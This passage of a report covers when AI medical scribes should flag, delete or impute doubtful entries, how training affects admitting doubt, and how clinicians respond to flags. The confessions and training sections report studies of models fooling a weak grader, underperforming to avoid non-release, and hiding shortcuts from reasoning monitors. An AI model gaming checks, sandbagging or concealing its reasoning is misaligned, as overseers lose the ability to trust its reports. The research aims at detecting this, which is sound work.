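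Jones and colleagues also proved a version of this. If a group's scores follow a common kind of symmetrical distribution, abstaining more raises the group's accuracy when it starts above 50% and lowers it when it starts below. Even where every group gained, the worst group did less well than it would have if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been spread evenly across the groups.

In the medical example, a model checks chest X-rays for fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, and models can learn to detect the tube instead. Such a model does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed. Abstaining on more X-rays sometimes helped this group and sometimes hurt it.

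Abstaining helped groups at more similar rates when the model's accuracy was first made more equal across them. Jones and colleagues did this by training models to do as well as possible on the worst-performing group before introducing a threshold. This method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and often nobody has recorded that.

A clinic could have the same problem if its software made errors in transcribing patients with a particular accent but gave those errors high confidence scores. A confidence threshold would mostly remove errors from other patients' notes. The overall error rate would fall, and the clinic would notice the problem only if it calculated the error rate separately for patients with that accent.

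### An entry already in the file

So far the assistant could either write a dose or withhold it. If an entry is already in the file, it can also flag the entry or replace it with an imputed value. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) draws a related distinction between systems that fall back on a person when they abstain and systems that fall back on another automatic method. Flagging is the first kind of fallback, and imputing is the second.

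Chow's reasoning extends to all these choices. The following is an illustration with invented numbers, for a batch of similar entries that the assistant doubts:

- p = 0.6, the chance that an entry is right
- E = 100, the cost of an error that stays in the file
- r = 5, the cost of having a person review an entry
- c = 0.8, the share of wrong entries that the reviewer catches and corrects
- V = 30, the value lost when the assistant deletes a right entry
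- q = 0.75, the chance that an inferred value is right

The value of p is realistic: 62% of the notes that Qwen rejected in Liu and Zhao's fullest check were sound.

| Choice | Average cost | With these numbers | If c is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the entry as it is | (1 − p)E | 40 | 40 |
| Flag it for review | r + (1 − p)(1 − c)E | 13 | 33 |
| Delete it | pV | 18 | 18 |
| Impute a value | (1 − q)E | 25 | 25 |

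Keeping an entry causes a loss of 100 in the 40% of cases where it is wrong. Flagging always causes a loss of 5 for the review, plus 100 in the 8% of cases where the entry is wrong and the reviewer misses it. Deleting causes a loss only if the entry was right, and imputing only if the inferred value is wrong.

Flagging is the best option only if a reviewer reads the flags carefully enough to catch more than 67.5% of the errors. Below that rate, deleting is best.

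With the good reviewer, flagging has the lowest expected loss for entries with between a 50% and about a 94% chance of being right. Above that range it is better to leave the entry alone, and below that range it is better to delete it. If the reviewer caught every error, the upper limit would be 95%, which is again Chow's rule with d = r/E. The limit also depends on the stakes. For a note about where a patient likes to park, E might be 6, and with r at 5, a review would hardly ever be worthwhile.

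Imputation needs more care than the table suggests. Inferred values can be right 75% of the time while entries are right 60% of the time only if the two often agree. When they differ, at most one can be right. If there is a 60% chance that the doctor said "sertraline 50 mg", the chance that she said 25 mg is at most 40%. Replacing 50 mg with 25 mg therefore has an expected loss of at least 60, more than any other choice in the table.

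The figure for imputing also assumes that nobody checks the new value. If the assistant marks it as inferred and sends it to the good reviewer, the expected loss is 5 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 100 = 10, which is lower than for flagging the old entry. This calculation assumes that she catches wrong inferences as often as wrong entries. If she catches fewer than 68% of wrong inferences, flagging the old entry has the lower expected loss.

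### What the costs leave out

The assistant can only estimate p, and the estimates in the experiments on confidence were often poor. Suppose it estimates that an entry has a 40% chance of being right when the true figure is 90%. On its estimate, the expected loss is 12 for deleting and 17 for flagging, so it deletes the entry. On the true figure, the expected loss is 27 for deleting and 7 for flagging.

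Flagging is the safer choice when p is uncertain. With a good reviewer, the loss from flagging stays between 5 and 25 for any p, compared with 0 to 30 for deleting and 0 to 100 for keeping. The reviewer also finds out whether the entry was right, which the clinic can use to improve its estimates. If the assistant deletes an entry and nobody checks it, the clinic doesn't find out whether the deletion was a mistake.

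The catch rate is just as uncertain and matters more, because the choice between flagging and deleting depends on it. It may fall as flags accumulate. A doctor who catches 80% of errors among five flagged entries may catch a smaller share among fifty, and r might rise if the queue delays her other work. The calculation treats each entry separately, so it can't show the point at which one more flag makes all the others less useful.

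The table's costs also cover only one use of each entry, though people and programs may use it many times. Suppose ten readers rely on an entry, and each bears the full cost of an error or a gap. Keeping it then costs 400, imputing 250 and deleting 180. Flagging costs only 85 if the review happens before the first reader uses the entry, because the clinic pays for one review and all ten readers benefit. If the review happens after the tenth reader, it helps none of them.

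Finally, the losses depend on whether anybody can undo the step. The loss of 30 for a wrongly deleted entry assumes that the entry is gone for good. If the clinic keeps old versions and restores half of the wrongly deleted entries before anyone needs them, that loss averages 15 and the expected loss from deleting is 9, lower than from flagging. But somebody has to notice the gap first, which is hard if the deletion left no tombstone. If the assistant destroys the only record of a penicillin allergy and the recording no longer exists, the loss could be far more than 30. Using an average loss also gives the same weight to a wrong dose that the pharmacist queries the next morning and one that the patient takes for a month.

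## Does training reward a system for admitting doubt?

A threshold is useful only if the system reports its doubts, which depends partly on what its developers rewarded. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers refine it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. If the grader gives no credit for "[dose unclear]", the model learns to write a dose even when it is unsure.

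### Why a guess beats a blank

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most tests of language models reward guessing over admitting doubt. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, and guessing is still the better choice when the chance is only 1%. Developers use these tests to decide which models are better, so they favour models that guess.

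In one example, the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the instructions. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, so it beats admitting doubt only if p is greater than t. Chow's rule sets the same kind of threshold, using losses instead of points.

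| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average points at 30% confidence | At 60% | At 80% | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues want to change the tests that developers already compete on. They argue that a special test for hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) would do little if all the other tests still rewarded guessing. Of ten popular tests they reviewed in 2025, nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide suggested that a partly made-up answer could score higher than "I don't know".

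*ConfidenceBench* does penalise bluffing, because it scores the confidence stated with each answer. On its four-option questions, someone who guesses blindly and claims to be 100% sure would get a Brier score of 0.75, four times as bad as if they had said 25%.

Speech recognition has a similar problem because its usual measure, the word error rate, counts a wrong word and a missing word as one error each. If a scraping chair drowns out a number, a scribe that guesses "fifty" might avoid an error that leaving a gap would guarantee. Scoring answers as right, wrong or "I don't know" would not fully solve this, because an entry such as "25 mg [inferred from March prescription]" fits none of the three. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that three categories are too few to cover hedged answers or differences in how serious an error is.

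Human ratings, like tests, can discourage a system from admitting doubt. Developers often train models on people's ratings of a model's answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. They also prefer answers that agree with them, according to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026). A doctor who rates her scribe's notes may well prefer the ones without brackets marking doubt.

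### Penalties can silence a model

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model trained with the same penalty, instead of only tested with it, can drift towards abstaining on every question, including those it can still answer.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and declining to answer scores 0. A model has a 90% chance of being right on the easy half of its questions and a 30% chance on the hard half. The best policy is to answer only the easy half, which earns an average of 0.3 points per question, whereas answering everything loses 0.6. If training mainly adjusts the model's general readiness to answer, it makes the model less likely to answer easy and hard questions alike. The average score then rises from −0.6 towards 0, which looks like progress on a chart but falls short of the 0.3 that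 the best policy earns.

Once the model has almost stopped answering, training does little to make it start again. If s is the model's chance of answering a question, the push that training exerts on s is multiplied by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers usually add a second push, back towards the model's original behaviour, but Che and colleagues proved that the same factor weakens it too.

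A common training method compares several attempts at the same question and rescales their scores. When nearly all the attempts are abstentions, the rescaling makes any penalty for a wrong answer act like a penalty of 1. A penalty of 4.5, meant to discourage answers below 82% confidence, then discourages only those below 50%.

Within ten training steps, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) stopped answering questions that it could demonstrably still solve. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters eventually recovered. This collapse happens only when answering every question loses points on average, questions share the part of the model that determines whether it answers, and abstaining is one of the outputs available to the model during training.

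Che and colleagues train a model to answer every question and state its confidence, and they score the answer and the confidence separately. Whoever uses the model then decides which answers to withhold. In their experiments, this improved coverage, accuracy and calibration.

### What abstention training teaches

When training to abstain does work, the gain may have little to do with better decisions about when to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* distinguishes two ways a model can make fewer errors at the same coverage. It can answer more questions correctly, or it can get better at withholding wrong answers.

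Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong. If it withholds 30 answers, 25 of which are wrong, then 15 of the remaining 70 are wrong, or 21%. If training also corrects four of those errors, 11 are wrong, or 16%. Someone who simply compared error rates before and after training would credit both improvements to the abstention training, even though the second has nothing to do with abstaining.

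The main comparison used TruthRL, a training method that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. When TruthRL's models abstained, the untrained model had got the question wrong 84.3% of the time, on average across three models and three sets of factual questions. Withholding the untrained model's answers when its semantic entropy was high did equally well, at 84.6%. Using token probabilities instead gave only 59.5%, so a comparison with that method alone would have made TruthRL's decisions about when to abstain look much better than they were. TruthRL's remaining advantage was that its answers were right more often.

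The study then trained the same models only to answer correctly and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold. A probe is a small program trained on answers marked right or wrong to predict errors from a model's internal activity. The table gives average error rates among the answers that were not withheld, at the same coverage as each abstention-trained method.

| Abstention training | With that training | Untrained model and probe | Accuracy-trained model and probe |
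|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Two of the three methods did worse than putting a probe on a model with no extra training. The small advantage over TruthRL came from the one reasoning model in the study, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. All three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tests covered only short factual questions, so the result may not apply to large commercial models or to medical notes.

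TruthRL's models were also hard to adjust. Changing the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to +0.5 and retraining moved coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. With a separate confidence score, the clinic could require 95% confidence for doses and 60% for parking preferences without retraining. But training for accuracy sometimes weakened the model's own confidence signals, so the probe had to be refitted. A clinic that changes its scribe's model should expect to refit the probe and redo its thresholds.

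### Confessions

A confidence score estimates how likely an entry is to be wrong, but it doesn't show how the system produced the entry. If the scribe copied 25 mg from the March prescription without marking it as copied, the doctor needs to know that even if the figure is right.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, was asked for a confession after it had given its answer. The confession had to list every instruction the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer had followed each one, and name any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate grader scored only the confession, for completeness and accuracy, and that score never affected the reward for the answer.

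On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess was higher. If it had misbehaved in half of the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess about one violation in eleven.

Separate rewards matter because a combined reward can penalize a system for admitting doubt. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a complete note but withdraws it if the note says that a dose is a guess. Even with a half-point bonus for honesty, a scribe that admits the guess scores half a point less than one that hides it. With separate rewards, the scribe keeps its point for the note and can earn another by reporting the guess. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares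 this to a tip line on which the model can report itself, collect the reward and keep what it gained by misbehaving.

A model could still try to fool the confession's grader. Barak and colleagues give the example of a programming task in which an honest solution passes 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, so training favours the trick. A lie in the confession might also succeed half the time. But a model that tricked the test can usually show exactly how, and the grader only has to check that one claim. If an honest confession convinces the grader more than half the time, training favours honesty.

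OpenAI tested this by using a weak grader to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the grader by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. During the same training, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every failure.

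The argument is weaker when the confession reports no problem, because checking that nothing went wrong takes about as much work as checking the whole answer. Most of the missed confessions in OpenAI's tests came from confusion, for example when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. A scribe could therefore confess that it took a dose from an old prescription, but it couldn't confess to mishearing "fifteen" as "fifty" if it hadn't noticed the error.

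Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had broken an instruction instead of saying it was unsure. When the model had behaved well, its confessions were already mostly accurate and changed little, with no sign of a surge in false confessions. Results worsened on one test, where the model had a reason to do badly on purpose because a score above 50% would stop its release. It often admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say why.

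Confessions also don't stop the misbehaviour, since the answer keeps its reward. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept on a limited scale. In the clinic, a confession would help only if the software stored it with the note, where the doctor would see it.

### When training punishes the admission

Reasoning models often mention their shortcuts in their written reasoning, which developers read to find out what a model is doing. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well, so training penalised the model for mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

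Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

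This was one small run, and it concerned reasoning, not flags in a record. Still, a scribe's developer could easily repeat the mistake. If doctors give lower ratings to notes with brackets and the developer trains on those ratings, the number of brackets will probably fall faster than the number of doubtful doses. The notes would look better, and the doctor would have fewer reasons to open the recording. The developer can't tell from the number of flags alone whether a new version of the software is more accurate or just flags fewer of its doubts, so someone has to compare a sample of unflagged entries with the source.

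Developers also can't count on written reasoning to reveal the doubts that a note leaves out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) finds that better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they do write. OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models improve. Confessions may stay useful for longer, because they worked even when the model answered without any written reasoning. But they cover only what somebody thought to ask about, so they can miss unexpected problems that written reasoning might reveal. In several of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor did better with the reasoning than with the confession.

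### Rewarding accurate flags

Rewarding every flag causes the opposite problem. The scribe would do best by flagging every line, and the doctor would soon have more brackets than she could check. The reward therefore has to depend on whether the flag was justified.

The Brier score does this, and Che and colleagues used it to train their model's stated confidence. If an entry has a chance p of being right and the system states a confidence of c, the average reward is

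1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The system controls only its stated confidence, c, and its average reward is highest when c equals p, the chance that it is right. For a dose with a 90% chance of being right, stating 90% earns 0.91 on average, while an overcautious 50% earns 0.75. For a dose with a 50% chance, stating 50% earns 0.75, while an overconfident 100% earns 0.50 on average. The clinic can still choose the confidence level below which the doctor sees a bracket.

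To calculate the score, somebody again has to check doses against the recordings, including doses the scribe didn't flag. A developer that erases its audio for privacy can still count flags and collect doctors' ratings, but training on those measures is the most likely to teach the scribe to leave its doubts out of the notes.

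## What do people do when a system says it is unsure?

Even if a well-trained scribe flags the doses it doubts, whether the flags help depends on the person who reads them. In the cost comparison for doubtful entries, flagging beat deleting only if the reviewer caught more than about two thirds of the errors.

Researchers who evaluate selective prediction often use answers that people gave without any AI for the cases where the system would abstain. This assumes that a doctor who reads "the model defers to you" decides exactly as she would have without a model.

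### A notice that changed the treatment

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The researchers wrote 45 cases based on real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a severe shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. They can occur together and each has its own treatment, so the clinicians made three decisions per patient.

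Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI tool gave every possible cause a score from 0 to 100. Of the clinicians, 125 saw all the scores. For the other 134, the tool replaced the scores that were likely to mislead with "the model defers to you" and still showed the patient's other scores. These clinicians first had to confirm that a deferral didn't mean the patient was free of the condition.

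The table covers only the decisions for which the tool's prediction was likely to mislead.

| What clinicians saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The misleading prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice in place of the prediction | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Misleading predictions led to more unneeded treatments and more missed ones. Withholding the predictions removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The difference between 55% and 62% accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. That rise matters because, in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one.

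The notice wasn't neutral. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took it as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. The causes that still had scores may also have come to mind more easily. If the tool shows a score of 85 for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure can look like the only cause.

There may also be a simpler reason. In the survey, an unsure clinician who did nothing was leaving out a treatment. Something similar could happen with a clinic's files, where a reader could easily mistake an allergy list that reads "latex, [entry removed, recording unclear]" for a list with one allergy.

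Clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice missed 30% of needed treatments without AI and 43% with the notice. Those who had used one missed 35% and 37%, and their accuracy was the same with the notice as without AI. People may learn with practice what a deferral means, but Jabbour and colleagues didn't test whether the difference between the groups was significant, and the 78 clinicians who had used a tool were also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians.

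The cases were written descriptions in an online survey, with no real patient at risk. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the results. The tool also had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. To imitate an imperfect system, they also hid some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those hidden. A real tool would have to rely on its own confidence, so it would probably hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

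### Should a flag show the doubtful value?

Abstaining worked better in a simpler task. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people to look for animals in 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, all of which an AI model had left unclassified because its confidence was too low. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when a message told them that the model had deferred, possibly because they expected a hard picture and looked more carefully.

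Showing the model's guess lowered people's accuracy on average. Compared with no message, a correct guess raised accuracy by 5.1 points, but a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The same pictures tended to be hard for both people and the model. Where the model was right, most people had already seen the answer, so the guess helped less.

*Know What Not To Know* (Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect in a study of 108 people. Participants decided whether a shopper's phrase described a laptop or a jacket, with help from software. On ambiguous phrases, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand", they were right 76% of the time with correct suggestions, 69% with none and 42% with wrong ones. More than half of those who got wrong suggestions said the software hadn't influenced them.

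These results bear on whether the clinic's assistant should write "sertraline 50 mg [dose unclear]" or just "sertraline [dose unclear]". Papenmeier and colleagues' figures show a gain of 7 points from a correct suggestion and a loss of 27 from a wrong one, compared with no suggestion, so showing suggestions helps overall only if more than 79% of them are right. Bondi and colleagues' figures put the break-even point at 63%. A dose that the assistant is 60% sure of is below both thresholds.

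The assistant could therefore keep the doubtful figure in storage but hide it until the doctor has listened to the recording. The exact break-even point would be different in a clinic. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results carry over to other data or to people with more expertise, although two wildlife experts who took the same survey also did better when told about deferrals. The people in both studies had no information that the software lacked, so a doctor with the recording should correct more errors than they did.

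A displayed value can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people could answer difficult questions or decline. The researchers chose questions that the AI got wrong. With AI answers available, people almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet nearly twice as confident. The results were the same whether people asked for the AI's answer or simply saw it on the screen.

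Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made people decline to answer more often, though still far less often than without AI. If the assistant fills in 25 mg, a doctor who doesn't remember the dose may be less likely to leave the question open than if she had found the dose blank.

### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Papenmeier and colleagues found no sign that flags make a product look incompetent. On a seven-point scale, people rated the performance of the abstaining software at 5.89, compared with 6.00 for the software that was always right. Ratings of competence and trustworthiness didn't differ significantly either.

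But people gave 5.75 to the software that was wrong on every ambiguous phrase, which is also not significantly lower. They mostly didn't notice that it had misled them. If a developer trains a scribe on doctors' ratings, those ratings may also hardly distinguish between a correct dose, a flagged gap and a wrong guess.

An AI adviser that sometimes abstains can make some people more willing to take its advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. They told one group that the adviser would speak only when its input was likely to help, and it then withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. The other group got advice every time. Both groups got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended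 option.

| How people rated their own financial skills | Accepted advice from the adviser that always spoke | From the adviser that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall in the bottom row could be chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was significant. Wolczynski and colleagues think that confident people get tired of weighing advice against their own judgement, and that occasionally getting no advice gives them a rest. The comparison group was also told twice to switch to an option that was no better than the obvious alternative, which may have annoyed people who thought they knew the subject.

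All the advice in this experiment was sound, and the adviser abstained at random. So the result is about how willing people are to listen, and being more willing helps them only if the advice is good. A doctor who sees fewer, better-chosen flags might pay more attention to each, but she might also question the unflagged doses less.

### Marking single words

A flag can cover a whole note or a single word. Experiments have given mixed results on whether marking single words is better, though it seems better because it shows the reader where to look.

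In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) studied professional translators correcting machine translations into Italian and Dutch. Some saw the doubtful words highlighted and others saw plain text. The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and statements turned into their opposites. Translators with highlights edited 16–20% more of these errors.

Most of the translators said that the highlights had not pointed them to errors they would have missed, and several found them distracting. Even highlights based on what earlier translators had changed got little praise, so more accurate flags may not be enough to make people like them. The highlights also didn't reliably save time. Two thirds of the translators who used them were slower with them on medical texts, and two thirds were faster on social media posts. In Italian, translators with highlights made more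 than twice as many edits as those without, while in Dutch they made about a third fewer. Only three translators worked in each condition per language, so individual habits could account for some of these differences.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, with answers from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. The display showed the model's uncertainty for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word, or did not show it.

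When shaded words showed the model's uncertainty, people agreed with the model slightly more often than when no uncertainty was shown (73% against 67%). When each reasoning step had a score, they checked less, opening the links in 32% of cases instead of 56% and searching the web in 25% instead of 34%. No display made their answers significantly more accurate. The scores for words and for reasoning steps came from different methods, so the level of detail may not be the only reason the results differed.

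Scores can apparently take the place of checking. *SpanUQ* (2026) points out a related risk of partial highlighting, which is that readers may assume somebody has checked the text without highlights. This is most dangerous for errors that a model repeats with confidence, since these get no highlight. In Liu and Zhao's audit of agents' notes, even the best checker missed 59% of the unsupported ones. Clinic notes with flags should probably also include a line saying that nobody has checked the rest.

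### Learning to read the scores

People can learn to correct for an overconfident system if they find out often enough whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots for a second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right. The dots were evenly split between the colours, so only the score could help them. After each of 50 rounds, they learned whether they had judged correctly.

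| How the AI's confidence related to its accuracy | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Matched reasonably well | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People compensated for scores that were consistently too high or too low, and ended up doing as well as those with sensible scores. Reversed scores were much harder to compensate for, and 44% of the people who got them never properly learned the pattern.

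The task was well suited to learning because feedback came at once and the scores separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer could have used them to judge 97% of the answers correctly. A doctor seldom finds out whether an unflagged dose was right, and many models' scores separate right from wrong far less well. A clinic could let its doctors practise on old notes that somebody has already compared with the recordings, but it would have to repeat the training whenever an update changed how the scores behaved.

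People can learn little from confidence scores that mislead in no consistent direction. In an experiment reported in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, then saw advice labelled high, medium or low confidence. The advice raised their accuracy by 20 points when correct advice was labelled high and wrong advice low, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. People followed wrong advice that was labelled high, and they often rejected correct advice because it was labelled low. So a false flag can lead a reviewer to change a correct entry, as well as wasting her time.

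Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moves towards the confidence the AI displays. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate how often language models are right, and more so when the explanations are longer. Matching the wording to the model's actual confidence reduced this overestimation. A short "[dose unclear at 03:12]" may therefore work better than a paragraph explaining why 50 mg is the likelier reading.

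### How much work do flags make?

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 entries, of which 5% are wrong. A program flags 80% of the wrong entries and, by mistake, 10% of the right ones. That makes 400 correct flags and 950 false alarms, so only about 30% of the 1,350 flags point to a real error. If the doctor needs two minutes to open each file and listen to the passage, checking every flag will take her 45 hours.

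Checking only the flagged entries is still far better than checking everything, which would take 333 hours. She spends under seven minutes per wrong entry she reaches, compared with 40 minutes if she checks the whole file. Of the 8,650 unflagged entries, 100 are wrong, or about 1.2%.

The totals change a lot with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Flags | Share that are right | Hours of review | Wrong entries without a flag |
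|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,350 | 30% | 45 | 100 |
| Half as many false alarms | 875 | 46% | 29 | 100 |
| Only 1% of entries are wrong | 1,070 | 7% | 36 | 20 |
| Gemma's rates from Liu and Zhao's fullest check | 785 | 26% | 26 | 295 |

In the third row, better transcription leaves the file with a fifth as many errors, but the doctor's workload falls only from 45 hours to 36, and 13 out of 14 flags are now false alarms. If a clinic installs a better scribe without changing its flagging threshold, its doctors will learn that flags are usually wrong.

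Bondi and colleagues' model deferred to people on only 1% of photographs. They estimate that it would send people about 1,000 of 109,000 photographs a month, which is at most three hours of work, but it was wrong about roughly 2% of the photographs it kept. That error rate may be fine for counting zebras, but a clinic wouldn't accept it for medication doses.

### Flags that nobody reads

The 45-hour figure is based on the doctor reading every flag. Hospitals have for decades used a similar warning, the alert that appears when a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled the research and found that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts.

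If the doctor dismissed 80% of the flags at random, she would open 270 of the 1,350 and reach only 80 of the 500 wrong entries. But *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a clinician may have a good reason to override an alert, such as a duplicate message or a risk she has already considered. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. A clinic that wants to know whether its flags work should therefore record why doctors dismiss them and check some of the dismissed entries, instead of only counting dismissals.

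People seem to pay less attention to each alert when they get more of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of UK hospitals in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study can't show that the alerts were the cause, because nurses on busier wards may both get more alerts and have less time.

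How people respond to a warning also depends on when it appears. Hospital doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that they quickly dismissed alerts that came at a bad moment, such as when they had just opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. They would probably dismiss a list of doubtful entries at login too. A doctor is more likely to deal with a doubtful dose if the flag appears next to it when she signs the note or renews the prescription.

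Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which answers that began "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on a model when it was wrong. Impersonal statements of uncertainty worked less well. Someone may read a flag in a record months later, so its wording also has to make clear what is in doubt. A reader is less likely to conclude that there was no dose from "[dose unclear]" than from "[entry removed]".

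Hospitals have also tried sorting alerts by severity, so that only the serious ones interrupt staff. If a fifth of the 1,350 flags concern doses and allergies, the doctor can check them all in nine hours. The note about where a patient likes to park can stay flagged without anyone having to act on it.

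## What does deleting doubtful entries do to the record that remains?

Deleting doubtful entries can make counts wrong, such as how many patients had side effects, even when every remaining entry is right. A doctor who can't keep up with 1,350 flags may still prefer an assistant that deletes what it doubts. For a single entry, that choice depends on how likely the entry is to be right and how much harm an error would do. When people use the record in bulk, it also depends on how the deletions affect the counts.

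### Three kinds of missing data

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, set out when an analyst can ignore the process that made some of the data go missing. Statisticians now distinguish three kinds of missing data, which Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses*, illustrate with a survey that asks teenagers about cannabis:

- **Missing completely at random:** a printer error leaves the question out of some questionnaires, so the missing answers don't differ systematically from the others.
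- **Missing at random:** users' answers are missing more often, but only because users more often come from poorer families, who are less likely to attend the clinic visit. The researchers know each family's circumstances, which fully explain the difference.
- **Missing not at random:** users skip the question because they fear that their parents or teachers will find out, and nothing else on file accounts for this.

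The name "missing at random" is confusing because the gaps in that example follow a clear pattern. Seaman, Galati and colleagues found in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (2013) that even statisticians had used the term inconsistently.

Most statistical software drops incomplete cases, and *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression* describes this as still the most common approach. If the data are missing completely at random, dropping cases makes the results less precise but doesn't bias them.

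Deletion can also be harmless in the other two situations, depending on the question. Hughes and colleagues explain that most comparisons stay unbiased if the outcome is unrelated to which cases are complete, once the analysis accounts for the other factors. Suppose cannabis users tend to skip the question, but whether they answer is otherwise unrelated to their later depression. Researchers can still compare depression between the users and non-users who did answer. But they can't use the same answers to estimate how many teenagers use cannabis, because the figure would be too low.

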